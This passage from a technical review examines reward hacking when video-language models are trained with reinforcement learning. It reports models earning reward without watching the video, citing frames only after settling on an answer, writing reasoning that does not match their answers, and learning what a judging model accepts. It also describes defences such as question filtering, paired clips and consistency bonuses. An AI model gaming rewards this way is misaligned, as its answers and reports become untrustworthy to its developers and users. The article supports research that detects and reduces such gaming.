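On questions about charts, a similar reward that used a model instead of a keyword rule to judge the evidence lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The study attributes the different result to the more reliable check. But the task also changed, and the same model judged evidence during training and measured hacking afterwards, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model learning what the judge accepts.

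### Removing questions that need no video

The simplest defence is to discard training questions that a model answers correctly in a blind test. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini in *Watch Before You Answer*, kept 181,710 of the 263,071 questions, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them with GRPO. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three video tests for different numbers of frames.

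| Model | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| SFT | 50.9 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Trained on all questions | 52.0 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| Trained on filtered questions | 56.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 |

The model trained on the filtered questions scored 4.6 to 6.2 points higher than the one trained on the full set, but SFT may account for much of the gap. The model trained on the full set is the published Video-R1, which went through SFT on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and SFT alone lowered the scores. The gain of 2.2 to 2.4 points over the untrained model is a safer estimate of the whole method's effect, though it doesn't show how much of that comes from the filter. A fair test would be to train the same starting model in the same way on both sets.

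Filtering after a single attempt also discards good questions, because some blind guesses are right. *CaptionQA* (2025), which builds questions about images, therefore asks a model each question ten times without the image, shuffling the options. It discards the question only if the model's score exceeds a limit set slightly above chance. If that limit were three correct answers in ten, a model guessing at random would still exceed it on 22% of four-option questions.

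A filter that removes questions a model can answer without the video becomes outdated as models improve. On Video-MME, GPT-4o scored 47.0% without the video and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.2%, so filtering with the newer model would remove questions that filtering with the older one kept. The filter also keeps questions that a model can answer from a single frame, and CLEVRER questions that it can answer by reporting the visible collisions.

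### Making the obvious answer wrong

Another approach keeps the tempting answer but makes it wrong. In the oven example, the cook would use a tea towel, and "oven gloves" would be one of the distractors. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) builds a test of 320 long-video questions this way. Each question has a distractor that looks right if you read only the question or see only a short, striking clip, and people check that the full video supports only one answer.

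*When Perception Collides with Priors* (2026) uses videos of surreal events and keeps a question only if a model answering without the video picks the ordinary option instead of the surreal one. Of the generated questions, 89.1% met this condition.

These questions make good tests, but training on them alone would create a new shortcut. If the ordinary option is always wrong, the model can earn the reward by choosing the strangest one, again without watching the video. A training set would need ordinary and surprising versions of the same scene.

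Paired videos make it harder to earn the reward without looking. For example, one clip shows a cook using gloves and a nearly identical one shows the cook using a tea towel, with the same question and options for both. If the reward requires both answers to be right, a model that always gives the same answer earns nothing, and one that chooses randomly between the two succeeds a quarter of the time. Unlike Xu's penalty, this rule requires a different answer only where the correct answer differs.

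*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes Minimal Video Pairs, a test with 55,000 questions about physical events that uses this scoring rule. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model at the time scored 40.2%, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing. Training on Ye and colleagues' paired plots made models read the picture, but only on simple still images with labelled points.

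Pairs are harder to make than single questions. If a program edits one clip to produce the other, the edit may leave traces that reveal which clip was edited, as with reversed videos. A model can also pass by noticing one static detail, such as the colour of a towel, so questions about motion or cause need pairs that differ only in the motion or cause being asked about.

### Rewards for using visual evidence

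A reward can also require evidence along with the answer. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) trains a model with GRPO to cite key frames in its reasoning and includes a reward that depends on those frames. Citations make a response easier to check, but the model can choose its answer first and then cite any frame that looks relevant. Unless someone has labelled the frames, a fixed rule can confirm only that a citation is present, not that the frame supports the answer.

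A program could remove the cited frames and check whether the answer changes, much as *Moment-Video* does with decisive events. That would catch many citations of frames the model didn't use, but it would also reject some citations of frames it did use. For example, if the gloves are visible throughout the clip, removing three frames shouldn't change the answer.

Liang and colleagues use a milder version of this idea. During training, they shuffle, crop or blank out a fifth of the frames and measure how much the model's probabilities for each token change. In a correct response, tokens that depend more on the video get more weight. The model also writes a summary of what separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and a second term gives more weight to tokens that fit this summary. The combined weight stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so a correct answer is never worth less than a wrong one,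 which can happen under Xu's penalty.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised the average over six video tests from 64.5% to 68.7%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary GRPO. The video-dependent part contributed about 2 points, since the average without it was 66.7%. These are averages over three runs. In the test with altered videos, the gap between the original and altered versions widened during training. Sensitivity to altered frames shows that the video affects the response, but the model may still interpret the video incorrectly.

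### Checking that the reasoning fits the answer

Rewarding only the answer can also lead a model to write reasoning that doesn't match its answer, as in the jigsaw experiments. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), the share of responses with this mismatch rose from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140. A reward based on ranking the responses in each group reduced the mismatch and improved accuracy. A separate model that scored the reasoning steps helped much less.

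*GRPO-CARE* (2025) uses a slowly updated copy of the model to judge how likely each response's reasoning makes the answer. Correct responses get a bonus if their reasoning makes it more likely than the reasoning in other responses does. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) needs no judge. It shuffles the answer options and has the model answer again from the same reasoning. The model gets the high bonus only if both answers are correct, so reasoning that merely ends in "therefore B" doesn't help once the correct answer has moved to option D.

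As with Yu and colleagues' extra rewards, neither bonus depends on whether the reasoning matches the video. A model could earn either one with "The tray is hot, so the cook must be using oven gloves", without looking at the cook's hands.
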